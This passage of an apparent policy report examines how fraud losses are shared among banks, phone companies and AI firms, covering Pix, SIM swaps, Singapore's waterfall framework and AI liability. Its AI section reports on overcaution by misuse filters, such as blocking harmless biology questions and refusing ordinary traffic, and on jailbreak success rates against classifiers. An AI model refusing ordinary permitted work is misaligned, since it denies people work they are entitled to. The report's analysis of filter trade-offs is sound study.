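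But more pressure to block can do great harm if the detector is poor. Zeimarani and colleagues added noise to the risk scores and measured the quality of the resulting scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. At an AUC of 0.82, the blocking policy still cut victims' losses by 27% and refused 1,954 legitimate payments. At 0.70, so many payments had the maximum score that the policy refused about 423,000 legitimate ones. Fraud losses and the harm from wrong refusals then totalled 7.8 times the money at stake, so doing nothing would have been much better.

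The loss figures in the table are probably too optimistic. The simulation applies each policy to every bank at once, and its mule accounts may be easier to spot than real ones. With six analysts and automatic blocking, 23% of victims' money was saved only because a bank stopped a mule from moving it on. The model also assumes analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review, and it leaves out any harm from delaying honest payments that they later release. Only about 6% of the blocking policy's alerts were for payments by victims, although some of the others were for transfers by mules.

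Between February and April 2026, Pix's refund mechanism recovered 14.2% of accepted value, compared with 11.4% in the simulation for that period. Since May, banks have had to trace the money into later accounts as well, which the simulation projects could raise recovery to about 24%.

Another change could be much harder on innocent people. Since September 2025, a bank that has marked a customer for fraud, or accepted a fraud report against one, has had to reject all Pix payments to or from that customer, except refunds. A mark lasts five years. Since September 2026, customers have been able to contest a mark and get a decision within seven days, but banks don't have to notify them of one until February 2027. Until then, some people may find out only when their payments fail. The simulation does not include these marks, so it can't show how many honest customers they affect.

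### New laws in Europe and Australia

The European Union's Payment Services Regulation would require a payment firm to fully refund a customer who is tricked into approving a payment by a scammer pretending to work for that firm, provided that the customer tells both the firm and the police. The receiving firm would have to freeze transactions it finds suspicious. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* adds that an online platform will be liable to the firm that paid the refund if the platform knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

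The regulation was close to adoption in late 2026 but did not yet apply. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The next formal step was a second reading in Parliament. Ecovis (2026), in *RegRally Insights*, expects the rules to apply about 21 months after publication, in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

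The refund for bank impersonation puts the whole loss on one firm, whereas the UK would split it between two. When the firm decides whether to block a payment, it doesn't know what the caller told the customer. A transfer to a new account might follow a call from a fake bank employee or a fake investment adviser. If one suspicious transfer in five involves bank impersonation, and the firm owes nothing for the others, it is liable on average for a fifth of the loss. That happens to be the right share in the earlier example with three bands of risk. After a fraud, though, the firm has a reason to dispute who the caller claimed to be.

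Platforms, by contrast, pay only if they ignore a warning, so this rule gives them little financial reason to look for scams nobody has reported. Once a warning arrives, removing the advert is the safe choice for the platform, even if the warning is wrong. Web hosts face the same choice when they receive copyright complaints.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025. It applies to industries the government designates, starting with banks, phone companies and some digital platforms. Firms in those industries must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, but they can recover money from a firm that breached its duties. If several firms did, each owes a share that reflects its responsibility for the loss.

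The Australian law also protects firms that block the wrong person. A firm that disrupts a suspected scam in good faith while it investigates has up to 28 days of protection from civil claims, as long as its response is proportionate and it promptly reverses any mistake. This makes firms less afraid to act quickly, but it also reduces their liability for wrong blocks, and large penalties for missing scams give them another reason to block. The requirement to reverse mistakes is therefore important, and regulators could check it by tracking how many blocks firms lift and how long they take.

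| Rule | Who pays | Effect on fraud | Evidence on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash machines | The bank, unless it proves fraud by the customer | Probably better security, but no matched fraud rates | No count of withdrawals wrongly refused |
| British cash machines, early 1990s | Usually the customer | Banks missed thefts by their own staff | No count, though banks wrongly accused some honest customers |
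| US chip cards since October 2015 | A merchant without a chip terminal, otherwise the issuer | Counterfeit debit fraud fell on PIN networks but not on signature networks | No count of good payments refused |
| US online debit payments | Merchants bear about 65% | The fraud rate rose gradually from 2011 to 2021 | Mostly estimates from companies selling fraud tools |
| Pix refund mechanism | Mostly the victim | 9% of accepted value recovered in 2025 | Simulated figures only |
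| EU Payment Services Regulation | The victim's payment firm for bank impersonation, with a claim against platforms that ignored a warning | Not yet in application | None yet |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Firms that breached their duties, in proportion to responsibility | Too early to measure | None yet |

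## Phone companies: SIM cards, SIM swaps and scam texts

When a bank texts a security code, it relies on the phone company to deliver the code to the right person. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets the phone company to move the customer's number to a new SIM card. The criminal then receives the bank's texts without needing access to the bank's systems or the customer's phone.

Suppose a thief already has a victim's online banking password from a fake website. At 9am the thief calls the phone company, claims to be the victim, says the phone fell in a lake and asks to activate a new SIM. By 9.20am the victim's phone has lost its signal. The thief logs in to the bank, adds a new payee and types in the code the bank has just texted to the new SIM, so the bank receives both the right password and the right code.

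The phone company could often prevent a fraudulent SIM swap cheaply by texting the old SIM and waiting for an objection, or by requiring a PIN the customer chose earlier. But many honest people ask for a new SIM because they have lost the old one, so they can't answer a text, and some will have forgotten the PIN.

In Britain, the EU and the United States, banks generally have to refund consumers for unauthorised payments. The carrier bears none of the loss unless somebody sues it, but it may lose a subscription if it refuses an honest customer. The blocking rule therefore implies that the carrier will be too lenient.

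### Fifty test calls to American carriers

For *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five US carriers, then called to request SIM swaps using only information an attacker could obtain. They succeeded 39 times out of 50, including all 30 attempts at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon.

Callers who failed one security question could usually try another. Some carriers accepted details of a recent payment, and an attacker could make that payment by buying a refill card and adding credit to the victim's account. Others accepted recently dialled numbers, and an attacker could trick a victim into dialling one. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to verify callers.

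The sample was small and covered only prepaid accounts, and the results are now almost seven years old. The researchers tested whether impostors could pass each carrier's checks but did not measure how many genuine customers failed them.

In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, adopted rules that would require carriers to use secure methods to identify customers before a SIM swap, notify customers of swap requests and offer free account locks. Shortly before the July 2024 deadline, the regulator suspended it indefinitely while the government's budget office reviewed the paperwork. The rules do not make carriers repay stolen money.

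Victims have had some success bringing their own claims against carriers. In 2024 a federal appeals court let Michael Terpin pursue one claim against AT&T over the theft of $24 million in cryptocurrency, though it rejected his others. In 2025 an arbitrator awarded $33 million to a T-Mobile customer who had also lost cryptocurrency. No bank had to replace either man's assets, so the carrier was the obvious firm to pursue. When someone loses $2,000 from a bank account, the bank will usually reimburse them but may not find it worthwhile to sue the carrier for so little.

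### Who paid in Spain, South Africa and India

In Spain, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The data-protection authority can separately fine a carrier for giving an impostor a duplicate SIM, and in 2022 it fined several carriers about €5.8 million in total. The firms' combined payments can therefore exceed the victim's loss, as Holmstrom's remedy for free-riding requires. But the fines don't depend on the amount stolen, so they give carriers only a rough incentive to prevent each theft.

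In *Nashua Mobile v GC Pale*, a customer lost money from a bank account after the carrier allowed a SIM swap. A South African court held that the carrier was not liable because the thief had also needed the customer's banking credentials. Under that reasoning, carriers would not be liable for most such thefts, since a thief nearly always needs a password as well as the phone number.

An official who decides such claims in the Indian state of Rajasthan reached the opposite result in 2021. He ordered Vodafone Idea to pay a customer more than 2.7 million rupees after the company issued a duplicate of the customer's SIM to an impostor.

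None of these three decisions or regimes assigned each firm a percentage of the loss. Percentages would be as hard to justify here as they are between ClearBank and HSBC, because either firm could have stopped the whole theft.

### A check for recent SIM swaps

A bank can protect itself if the carrier tells it when a number has just moved to a new SIM. Before it texts a code or releases a payment, the bank sends the carrier the customer's number and a period, such as 72 hours. The carrier replies yes if the number moved to a new SIM within that period, and no otherwise. After a yes, the bank can hold the payment or identify the customer some other way.

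Mozambique is the usual example of carriers helping banks stop SIM-swap fraud. The security company Kaspersky describes the system in *Large-scale SIM swap fraud* (2019). The country's largest bank had been seeing about 17 cases a month. Carriers then gave banks a way to check for recent swaps, and most banks blocked transactions for 48 hours after a swap, while others blocked them for 72. Kaspersky found almost no further cases at the banks that used the system.

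The check probably caused much of the fall, since the fall is large and the mechanism is simple. But there was no comparison group, and Kaspersky did not count the honest customers who replaced a SIM and then had payments blocked by their banks.

Suppose a bank has a million customers, who replace their SIM once every two years on average, and 17 of them fall victim to a SIM swap each month. At any moment, about 4,100 customers will have changed SIM in the past 72 hours, and only about two of them will be victims. Blocking only payments to new payees during those 72 hours, rather than all payments, would still stop most thieves and inconvenience far fewer customers.

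In Kaspersky's account, banks and carriers cooperated without a rule making carriers share the loss. A contract can be enough because the bank already has a reason to buy the carrier's information. If each of the 17 frauds cost the bank $2,500, stopping them all would save it about $43,000 a month, which would pay for more than two million queries at two cents each.

But the contract doesn't make the carrier's shops more careful. A carrier that charges for queries even earns money from a check that banks need because its own security is poor. The check also doesn't protect victims whose email provider or cryptocurrency exchange doesn't use it. India's blunter rule covers them too. Since late 2022, carriers there have had to block texts for 24 hours after a SIM change, which also stops honest customers with replacement SIMs from receiving codes by text.

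### Singapore's waterfall

Singapore was possibly the first country to include phone companies in a scheme for reimbursing fraud victims, according to *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims* (Tham, 2024). Its Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024, covers fake websites and scam texts, but not SIM swaps as such.

A loss qualifies only if a criminal posed as a legitimate organisation, the victim followed a link and entered account details on a fake site, and the criminal used those details to make an unauthorised payment. According to A&O Shearman's *Combatting Payment Account Fraud* (2025), the framework excludes losses where the victim gave their details by phone or text, losses caused by malware, losses suffered by business customers, and payments the victim meant to make. The British rental company's £20,000 loss would not have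 qualified, because the company was a business customer and meant to make the payment.

Banks and e-wallet firms have five duties, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) lists in detail:

- For 12 hours after someone activates a digital security token (or logs in to an e-wallet on a new device), the firm must not allow high-risk actions such as adding a payee.
- It must send an immediate alert when this happens, and when someone takes a high-risk action.
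- It must send an immediate alert for every outgoing payment.
- It must run a reporting line day and night, and give customers a "kill switch" to block their own account.
- Since 16 June 2025, it has had to watch for phishing thefts that rapidly drain an account. It must block a suspicious payment until the customer confirms it, or notify the customer and block or hold it for 24 hours.

The fifth duty applies when an account that held at least S$50,000 loses more than half its balance within 24 hours (Goh and Tok, 2024, *Singapore to implement shared responsibility framework for phishing scams*).

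Phone companies have three duties, all about texts. They must accept texts with a named sender only from authorised aggregators (firms that send bulk messages for businesses), and block such texts from anyone else. They must also scan all texts for links that match a designated database of known malicious sites.

The bank is first in line for liability, so it alone pays if both firms breached a duty. The phone company pays only if it breached a duty and the bank complied. If both complied, the customer bears the whole loss but can still go to court or to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre. A firm's liability has no cap.

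### One claim through the waterfall

Suppose a customer with S$60,000 in the bank gets a text that appears to come from the bank. She follows the link and enters her details on a fake site. The thief activates a security token at 10pm, waits out the 12 hours and adds a payee the next morning. At 10.05am the thief sends S$20,000, and at 10.10am tries to send another S$15,000.

The first payment is a third of the balance, so it doesn't meet the test for draining an account. The second would bring the total to S$35,000, more than half of the balance. A bank that complies with the fifth duty stops the second payment, but the customer has already lost S$20,000.

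| Did the bank comply? | Did the phone company comply? | Stolen | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, it let the second payment through | Yes or no | S$35,000 | The bank |
| Yes | No, it missed a link in the database | S$20,000 | The phone company |
| Yes | Yes, the link was too new to be in the database | S$20,000 | The customer |

The victim has 30 days from the bank's alerts to report the theft, but should report it as soon as possible. The bank checks whether the claim qualifies and brings in the phone company. The two firms then investigate separately and at the same time, within 21 business days for a simple case or 45 for a complex one. According to IMDA, each firm assesses whether it met its own duties, so a customer who doubts the findings has to challenge them elsewhere.

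If the link had arrived by email or through a messaging app, the phone company would probably owe nothing, even if its text filter was poor. Mondaq's *Proposed enhancements to the E-Payments User Protection Guidelines and Shared Responsibility Framework* notes that the 2023 proposal made phone companies liable only for scams sent by text. The regulators declined requests to include messaging platforms and social media.

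A phone company that breaches its duty pays nothing if the bank has breached one too. If banks breached a duty in one qualifying case out of five, the phone company would pay in at most four-fifths of the cases in which it had breached its own duty. The order of liability therefore slightly weakens the phone company's incentive to take care, but the bank's incentive doesn't depend on what the phone company does.

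### Why the order is fixed

Singapore's authorities wanted "a practical means for more straight-forward assessment" of who should pay, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore mulls having banks and telcos compensate scammed customers in full* (2023). Banks come first in that assessment because they hold the customer's money, and phone companies come second because they only provide the infrastructure for texts.

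A proportional split would require someone to decide how much the bank's missing alert and the phone company's missed scam link each contributed to the loss. The waterfall avoids this argument, and one firm pays the customer. But if the bank has failed even in a small way, the phone company pays nothing, even when its own failure was serious.

For simplicity, the authorities did not divide the loss between firms. But that doesn't explain why the customer should bear all of it when both firms comply, since the firms could have split it equally, as in the earlier two-firm model.

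In Parliament, the minister Alvin Tan gave a different kind of reason for limiting the framework, arguing that compensating customers for payments they had authorised might make them less careful or lead some to collude with scammers, and that other customers would end up paying. That argument is weaker for the cases the framework does cover, because he accepted that victims of unauthorised payments generally had not known about or agreed to them.

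### Ticking the boxes

The opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked Tan whether the waterfall gave banks a "free pass" once they had met four duties (the fifth came later), and whether a bank that was negligent in some other way could pass the loss down the waterfall. Tan pointed to banks' voluntary goodwill payments and the need for a fair balance, but he did not say that other negligence would make a bank liable under the framework. The Leader of the Opposition's *Ensuring Government’s Shared Responsibility Framework for Equitable Sharing of Losses* (2023) reproduces the exchange.

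Her criticism seems to describe the incentive correctly. A phone company must block links in a designated database. If it built a system that also recognised new scam links, it would protect more customers but save nothing under the framework, because it already owes nothing for links outside the database. All four Singaporean phone companies said in October 2024 that they already met their three duties, nearly two months before the framework began. The threat of liability could still keep them meeting those duties, but it gave them no obvious reason to do more.

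The bank duties have a similar gap. The account-draining test requires a loss of more than S$25,000, but the average phishing loss from 2021 to mid-2023 was about S$3,900. Most victims would therefore have got no help from the one duty that requires banks to look for suspicious payments. A bank can also meet the alert duty even if the alert comes too late to save the money. For the sitting of 3 February 2026, a member of Parliament asked about payments that go through within seconds despite alerts (Mondo Visione, *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*, 2026).

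Alerts can count against the customer. *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed* (Toh, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which a man lost a S$3,456 claim against his bank after criminals obtained his card details. The Small Claims Tribunal did not consider it grossly negligent to give away card details or a one-time code, but it held his failure to act on repeated alerts against him. A bank therefore has reason to send alerts both to stop fraud and to protect itself against claims.

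Fixed duties have some advantages, though. Phone companies know what they must do and where their liability ends, which is why Commsrisk's *Singapore Proposes Telcos and Banks Will Share Liability for Smishing Losses* argued that businesses should be open to such rules. Regulators can also add duties as scams change. They added checks for account draining after public consultation, and separate guidelines have required banks since June 2025 to be able to detect and block suspicious transactions at all times. Firms gain little from going beyond the list of duties, so their effort will last only if regulators keep revising it.

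### What happened to losses and claims

There is no public count of payouts under the framework, so nobody outside the firms and regulators can tell how often banks or phone companies have breached their duties. Tan said in 2023 that the authorities had no data on possible breaches but would track them once the framework began.

The framework covers only a small part of the problem. Phishing cost victims S$13.3 million in the first half of 2024, or 3.4% of the S$385.6 million lost to all scams, and some of that phishing would not have qualified. *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data* (Banks, 2026) reports that victims moved the money themselves in more than 80% of scams in the first half of 2026, and the framework does not cover those payments.

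The disputes centre handled 1,515 fraud and scam claims in the year to June 2026, up 18% (Chor, 2026, *Fraud, scam claims against S'pore financial firms rise for third year*). These figures don't measure how much fraud took place, since publicity about the framework could have led more victims to complain. In 54% of the claims, criminals had used the customer's credentials, but the customer could not work out how the payments had happened. These customers would struggle to show that the loss began with a link to a fake site, as the framework requires.

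Many victims get money by negotiating instead. In 63% of the fraud and scam claims the centre completed, the customer accepted an offer at mediation. A 74-year-old woman sent about S$1.2 million to scammers and repeated their cover story when the bank questioned her. She would have received nothing under the framework, but she accepted the bank's goodwill offer of 10%.

Even a clear fall in phishing after December 2024 would be hard to credit to the framework, because other measures against scam texts were already in place. From January 2023, Singapore required businesses to register the sender names they use in texts. Scam cases involving texts fell 70% in the next three months, according to an IMDA official in The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing*. The registry and the scam filters blocked more than 20 million texts before the framework began. But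 criminals can send links by other routes, and total phishing losses still rose from S$7.3 million in the first half of 2023 to S$13.3 million in the first half of 2024.

Banks also began letting customers lock part of their savings against digital transfers, and Parliament gave police the power to restrict the banking of people they believe scammers are targeting. To isolate the effect of liability, researchers could compare phishing losses just above and just below the S$50,000 balance at which the fifth duty starts, before and after June 2025. Banks have the data, but no such comparison is public.

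### Texts, numbers and people wrongly cut off

There is no published error rate for the 20 million blocked texts, and some could have been legitimate, such as appointment reminders or delivery notices. When Singapore's registry became compulsory, phones began to show "Likely-SCAM" as the sender of texts from businesses that had not registered. If a clinic missed the deadline, its patients would have seen that label on its texts. The label does less harm than a block because patients can still read the message, but some will delete it.

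The waterfall gives phone companies little reason to do more than match known links, since that is enough to avoid liability. This discourages better detection, but it also limits over-blocking because they don't need to block every text that looks odd. Banks can more easily make mistakes under the fifth duty, since a customer paying for a renovation may also move more than half of a large balance in a day. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, expected some customers to face more inconvenience with large payments but did not estimate how many (MAS and IMDA, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Infocomm Media Development Authority Of Singapore Announce*, 2024).

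Police orders are a separate risk. A Singapore law passed in September 2026 lets police order banks and phone companies to share information and disable scam accounts. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of Parliament worried about innocent people losing access to their bank accounts. As with the Thai freezes, a firm that obeys an order does not choose its own blocking threshold.

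Large fines for improperly registered SIMs can give phone companies a reason to disconnect legitimate customers. Many countries require carriers to record the identity of everyone who uses a SIM, partly so that police can trace criminals. In 2015 Nigeria's telecoms regulator fined the carrier MTN $5.2 billion, or about $1,000 per SIM, for failing to disconnect about 5.2 million improperly registered SIMs. It later cut the fine by more than two-thirds. At the original penalty, if an ordinary line brings in $50 in future profit, a carrier following the blocking rule would disconnect any line with more than a 4.8% chance of being improperly registered. It could disconnect up to 19 properly registered customers for each improperly registered one.

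In April 2022 Nigeria's government directly ordered carriers to block outgoing calls from SIMs that their owners had not linked to a national identity number. The order affected about 73 million lines, more than a third of the country's total, so most must have belonged to ordinary people. People without an accepted identity document, including many refugees, may be unable to get a SIM legally, and then they can't receive a bank's security codes either.

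## What model providers, deployers and agent platforms can see, and who is liable now

By the time a phone company scans a scam text, an AI agent may have written it, chosen the recipients and sent it. Suppose the man behind the "safe account" call had signed up for a customer-messaging product built on another company's AI model, and had an agent send his texts. The model provider, the deployer and the agent platform would each have seen a different part of the fraud, and each would have had a chance to stop him before the phone company or either bank could.

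| Firm | What it can usually see | What it can do | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, answers and the model's requests to use tools | Refuse, switch to a weaker model, suspend the deployer's account | Who the end user is and what authority that person has |
| Deployer | The customer's name, payment details, stated business and history in the product | Check identity, limit features, close the account | What the customer does in other products |
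| Agent platform | What the agent sends, to whom, how often and what it pays | Remove tools, cap volume or spending, hold an action until a person approves it | Why the user wants the action and what the recipient believes |

One company can fill all three roles. OpenAI makes AI models, builds them into ChatGPT and runs a coding agent called Codex, so when customers use its products, it can combine what a model provider, a deployer and an agent platform would each see.

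The model provider can't tell much from the text about whether a message is fraudulent, because a real bank might also ask a customer to call about a suspicious payment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the same difficulty with hacking, because breaking into a network can be a crime or a routine security test, depending on who does it and with what authorisation.

The deployer may know that this customer registered as a florist, which makes a message in a bank's name suspicious. The agent platform may see 5,000 copies of that message going to people who have never bought flowers. But a deployer that asks only for a card number knows little more than the model provider, and a real bank might text thousands of customers after an outage.

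Model providers also have fairly blunt ways to respond. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, lists several, including closer monitoring, a stricter filter and a ban. Banning a deployer's account also cuts off all of its honest customers. If the deployer includes an identifier for each end user in its requests, OpenAI can act against one person instead.

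### Privacy settings, resale and open models

A criminal can split a fraud into separate requests, asking for polite wording in one session, a program to sort phone numbers in another, and a sending schedule from a second account. Each request looks ordinary, so the provider would have to store and compare the requests to spot the fraud. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for keeping business customers' data for 30 days, a policy that began with its Fable 5 model.

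Many businesses had agreements for "zero data retention", under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic extended the new policy to these customers, including those that used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A provider sees much less without stored data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for such customers were run on each interaction separately.

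Regulated firms in particular found the storage hard to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that look for patterns without requiring their own staff to read the text. In Anthropic's system, the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, and automated warnings go to the customer's staff. In OpenAI's, OpenAI sees only the type and severity of an alert, and a customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the content.

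These systems suit a bank that wants to know when a thief is using an employee's password. They work less well when the wrongdoer is the deployer's own customer, because the deployer that receives the warning also earns money from the account. A model provider that knows only an alert's type and severity would struggle to judge whether the deployer had responded properly, which would matter in any later dispute over fault.

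Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on their own computer, where the provider can't read the prompts or suspend the user. Writing a scam text doesn't require a very capable model, so a provider that blocks the request may only push the criminal to a downloaded one. The agent platform, the phone company and the banks would still have a chance to stop him.

### How often misuse filters are wrong

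AI companies publish more about their filters' mistakes than banks or phone companies do, but most of it concerns biological weapons and hacking. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters don't cover fraud and scams, though the company has separate filters for some of the topics they exclude. The figures below therefore show what filters can do, but not how well they catch fraud.

In 2025 Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But the first version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes its replacement.

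The new version has two stages. A check that uses little compute flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and a filter that uses more examines those. Anthropic explains that many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it passes suspicious exchanges on without refusing them. A summary by the United Nations University (UNU) gives a final false-positive rate of 0.05%. In a million exchanges, the first stage would flag about 55,000, and the system would refuse about 500, compared with 3,800 under the old version.

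The new version was also the hardest to break of the systems compared, after experts had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it. It stopped more attacks while refusing fewer ordinary requests, which a lower blocking threshold can't explain, so this is good evidence of better detection.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% can mean many wrong refusals for each correct one. At that rate, a filter would refuse 500 of every million exchanges. If ten of the million were real attempts at serious misuse and the filter caught all ten, the other 490 refusals would affect honest users, or 49 for every attempt.

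When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model instead, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic chose this over withholding Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filter.

In a small, unofficial test in June 2026, a tester who goes by seconds0 put 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5, and the filter blocked 43. It blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that, by Anthropic's own early figure, the filter was triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures could be right, since most sessions aren't about biology.

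In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%. It checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests but did not publish a catch rate, so some of the drop could have come from a higher threshold, which would also let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says Fable 5.1, the next version, has fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but its filters still trigger more often than those of the weaker Opus 5.

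Sending a question to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it, just as a partial hold does less harm than freezing an account. A student asking about cell division still gets a decent answer, but a virologist who needs the stronger model gets little from the substitute.

The blocking rule can justify a very low threshold when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose a wrong block costs £1. If letting a harmful request through causes £1 million of harm on average, the provider should block at a probability of about one in a million. If the request leads to an average APP fraud of £1,110, the threshold is about one in 1,100. A provider that applied its threshold for biological weapons to scam texts would therefore over-block badly.

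OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, can help show whether a filter has become more accurate or just stricter. One test in the system card covers the model alone, and the other, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers the model with its safeguards.

| Biology test | Model | Harmful requests refused or answered safely | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
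| OpenAI, severe risks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI, severe risks | GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 2.2% |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

On both tests the newer model stops more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Statisticians separate skill from caution with a measure called d′, which is zero for a filter that guesses at random and rises as the filter gets better at telling the two kinds of request apart. On OpenAI's test, d′ rises from about 3.9 to 4.9, which suggests that detection really did improve. On SecureBio's test, it slips from about 2.7 to 2.6, which looks more like a lower threshold. (The measure assumes that the filter's scores follow bell curves with equal spread, so small differences don't mean much.)

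At SecureBio's rates, if 100 of a million biology requests were harmful, the newer model would stop about 17 more harmful requests than the old one and about 37,000 more harmless ones. The rates would probably be different in real traffic, because test questions are not a random sample of what people ask.

By late November 2026, Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei thought the existing filters fell short of what stronger models need. Holding back a model doesn't add to a count of wrong refusals, even though it denies the model to every honest person who would have used it.

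Researchers have also built public tests of wrongful refusal. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. Tests like this help people compare models, but they can't measure how often a particular product wrongly refuses its users' requests.

Deployers and independent agent platforms publish no comparable false-positive data. If a messaging product rejects a real clinic's appointment reminders, or an agent platform suspends the clinic's account, the model provider's figures won't include the mistake. These errors add to the provider's own, just as banks' errors add up when a payment has to pass several banks' filters.

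Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. As with the Thai account freezes, the share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure how often it bans accounts by mistake. Someone who is wrongly banned may find it easier to sign up with a competitor than to appeal.

### Verified access for security and biology

If a filter can't distinguish a security tester from a burglar by their questions, the provider can ask users for proof of who they are. In 2025, Anthropic let some users bypass certain filters after staff had checked their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security (Anthropic). Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology filters.

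OpenAI runs similar schemes for biology and cybersecurity. Its figures for Daybreak Blue, a form of access for people who defend computer systems, show how much standard safeguards can hinder their work. Defenders sometimes need to build a working demonstration of an attack to confirm that a flaw is dangerous. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised tests that simulate an attacker, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

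Even for these users, the model fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. For accounts OpenAI considers risky, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. In effect, OpenAI sets different blocking thresholds for different users.

This can improve accuracy because identity is evidence about intent, but it also creates new ways to make mistakes. A criminal who steals a vetted user's account gets the looser filter, which is why OpenAI requires extra account security for Daybreak Blue. An independent researcher with no employer to vouch for her may fail the checks despite having a good reason to ask. To measure the scheme's false positives, a provider would have to count the honest applicants it turned away, and ideally those who gave up before applying.

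For fraud, a deployer could do some of this checking. A bank that wants realistic scam messages for staff training could prove that it is a bank, and the provider could then allow requests it would refuse from the florist.

### What the law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if they took care. If a defective model makes a finished product defective, the model's maker and the product's maker can be jointly and severally liable. A criminal's part in causing the harm doesn't reduce what the makers owe the victim.

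This wouldn't help most fraud victims, even though it looks like a shared-loss rule for AI misuse. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. A claim for the rental company's £20,800 would fail on both counts even if Britain were still in the EU. Someone who lost family photos because a criminal hijacked an AI agent would have a better case, provided the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

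The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable if the software makes the product defective. The deployer may then be the only AI firm the victim can pursue.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue a firm for carelessness by giving victims better access to evidence and letting courts presume, in some cases, that the firm's breach of duty had led to what the AI did. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fraud victims who want to sue an AI company in Europe therefore depend mostly on each country's ordinary law of fault.

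The United States has no general law that divides losses from AI misuse. Platforms' immunity from liability for their users' posts applies to material somebody else created, and courts have not settled how far it covers text from a company's own model.

One of the closest tests of shared liability so far is a Florida mother's lawsuit against Google and the chatbot company Character Technologies after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let claims proceed against both companies, including a claim that Google had supplied a component of the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided how to divide the damages. State attorneys general have also sued chatbot companies, largely over harm to children and other users. These cases do not establish what an AI firm owes a third party defrauded by one of its users.

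California has gone a little further by statute. Since January 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another firm was at fault, so a model provider and a deployer can still blame each other. A separate California law on the safety of the most advanced models allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the money doesn't compensate victims. Like the Spanish fines over SIM swaps, these fines give firms only a rough incentive to prevent each loss.

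### Contracts and purchases by AI agents

With so little settled law, contracts determine much of who is liable. Model providers commonly promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over what a model produces. For misuse, the deployer usually agrees to follow the provider's usage policy and to cover the provider's losses if a breach leads to a claim. The provider typically caps its liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a deployer that had paid £6,000 that year could recover at most £6,000 from the provider, even if a fraud had cost it £20,800.

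A victim who never signed the contract isn't bound by it and can sue whichever firms the law allows. But the contract may make the deployer bear the final cost, and the deployer could be a company with five employees. If it goes bankrupt, the provider would recover little from the deployer's promise to cover it, just as HSBC would have recovered little from an insolvent ClearBank.

Purchases by AI agents add a payment firm and a shop to the chain. Visa and Mastercard have introduced ways for shops to recognise approved agents, and for agents to pay with a restricted token instead of the card number. These mostly extend the existing card system, so the shop often still bears the loss from online fraud. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, the shop remains the seller and handles refunds and disputes. The protocol does not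 automatically make the agent platform share a fraud loss.

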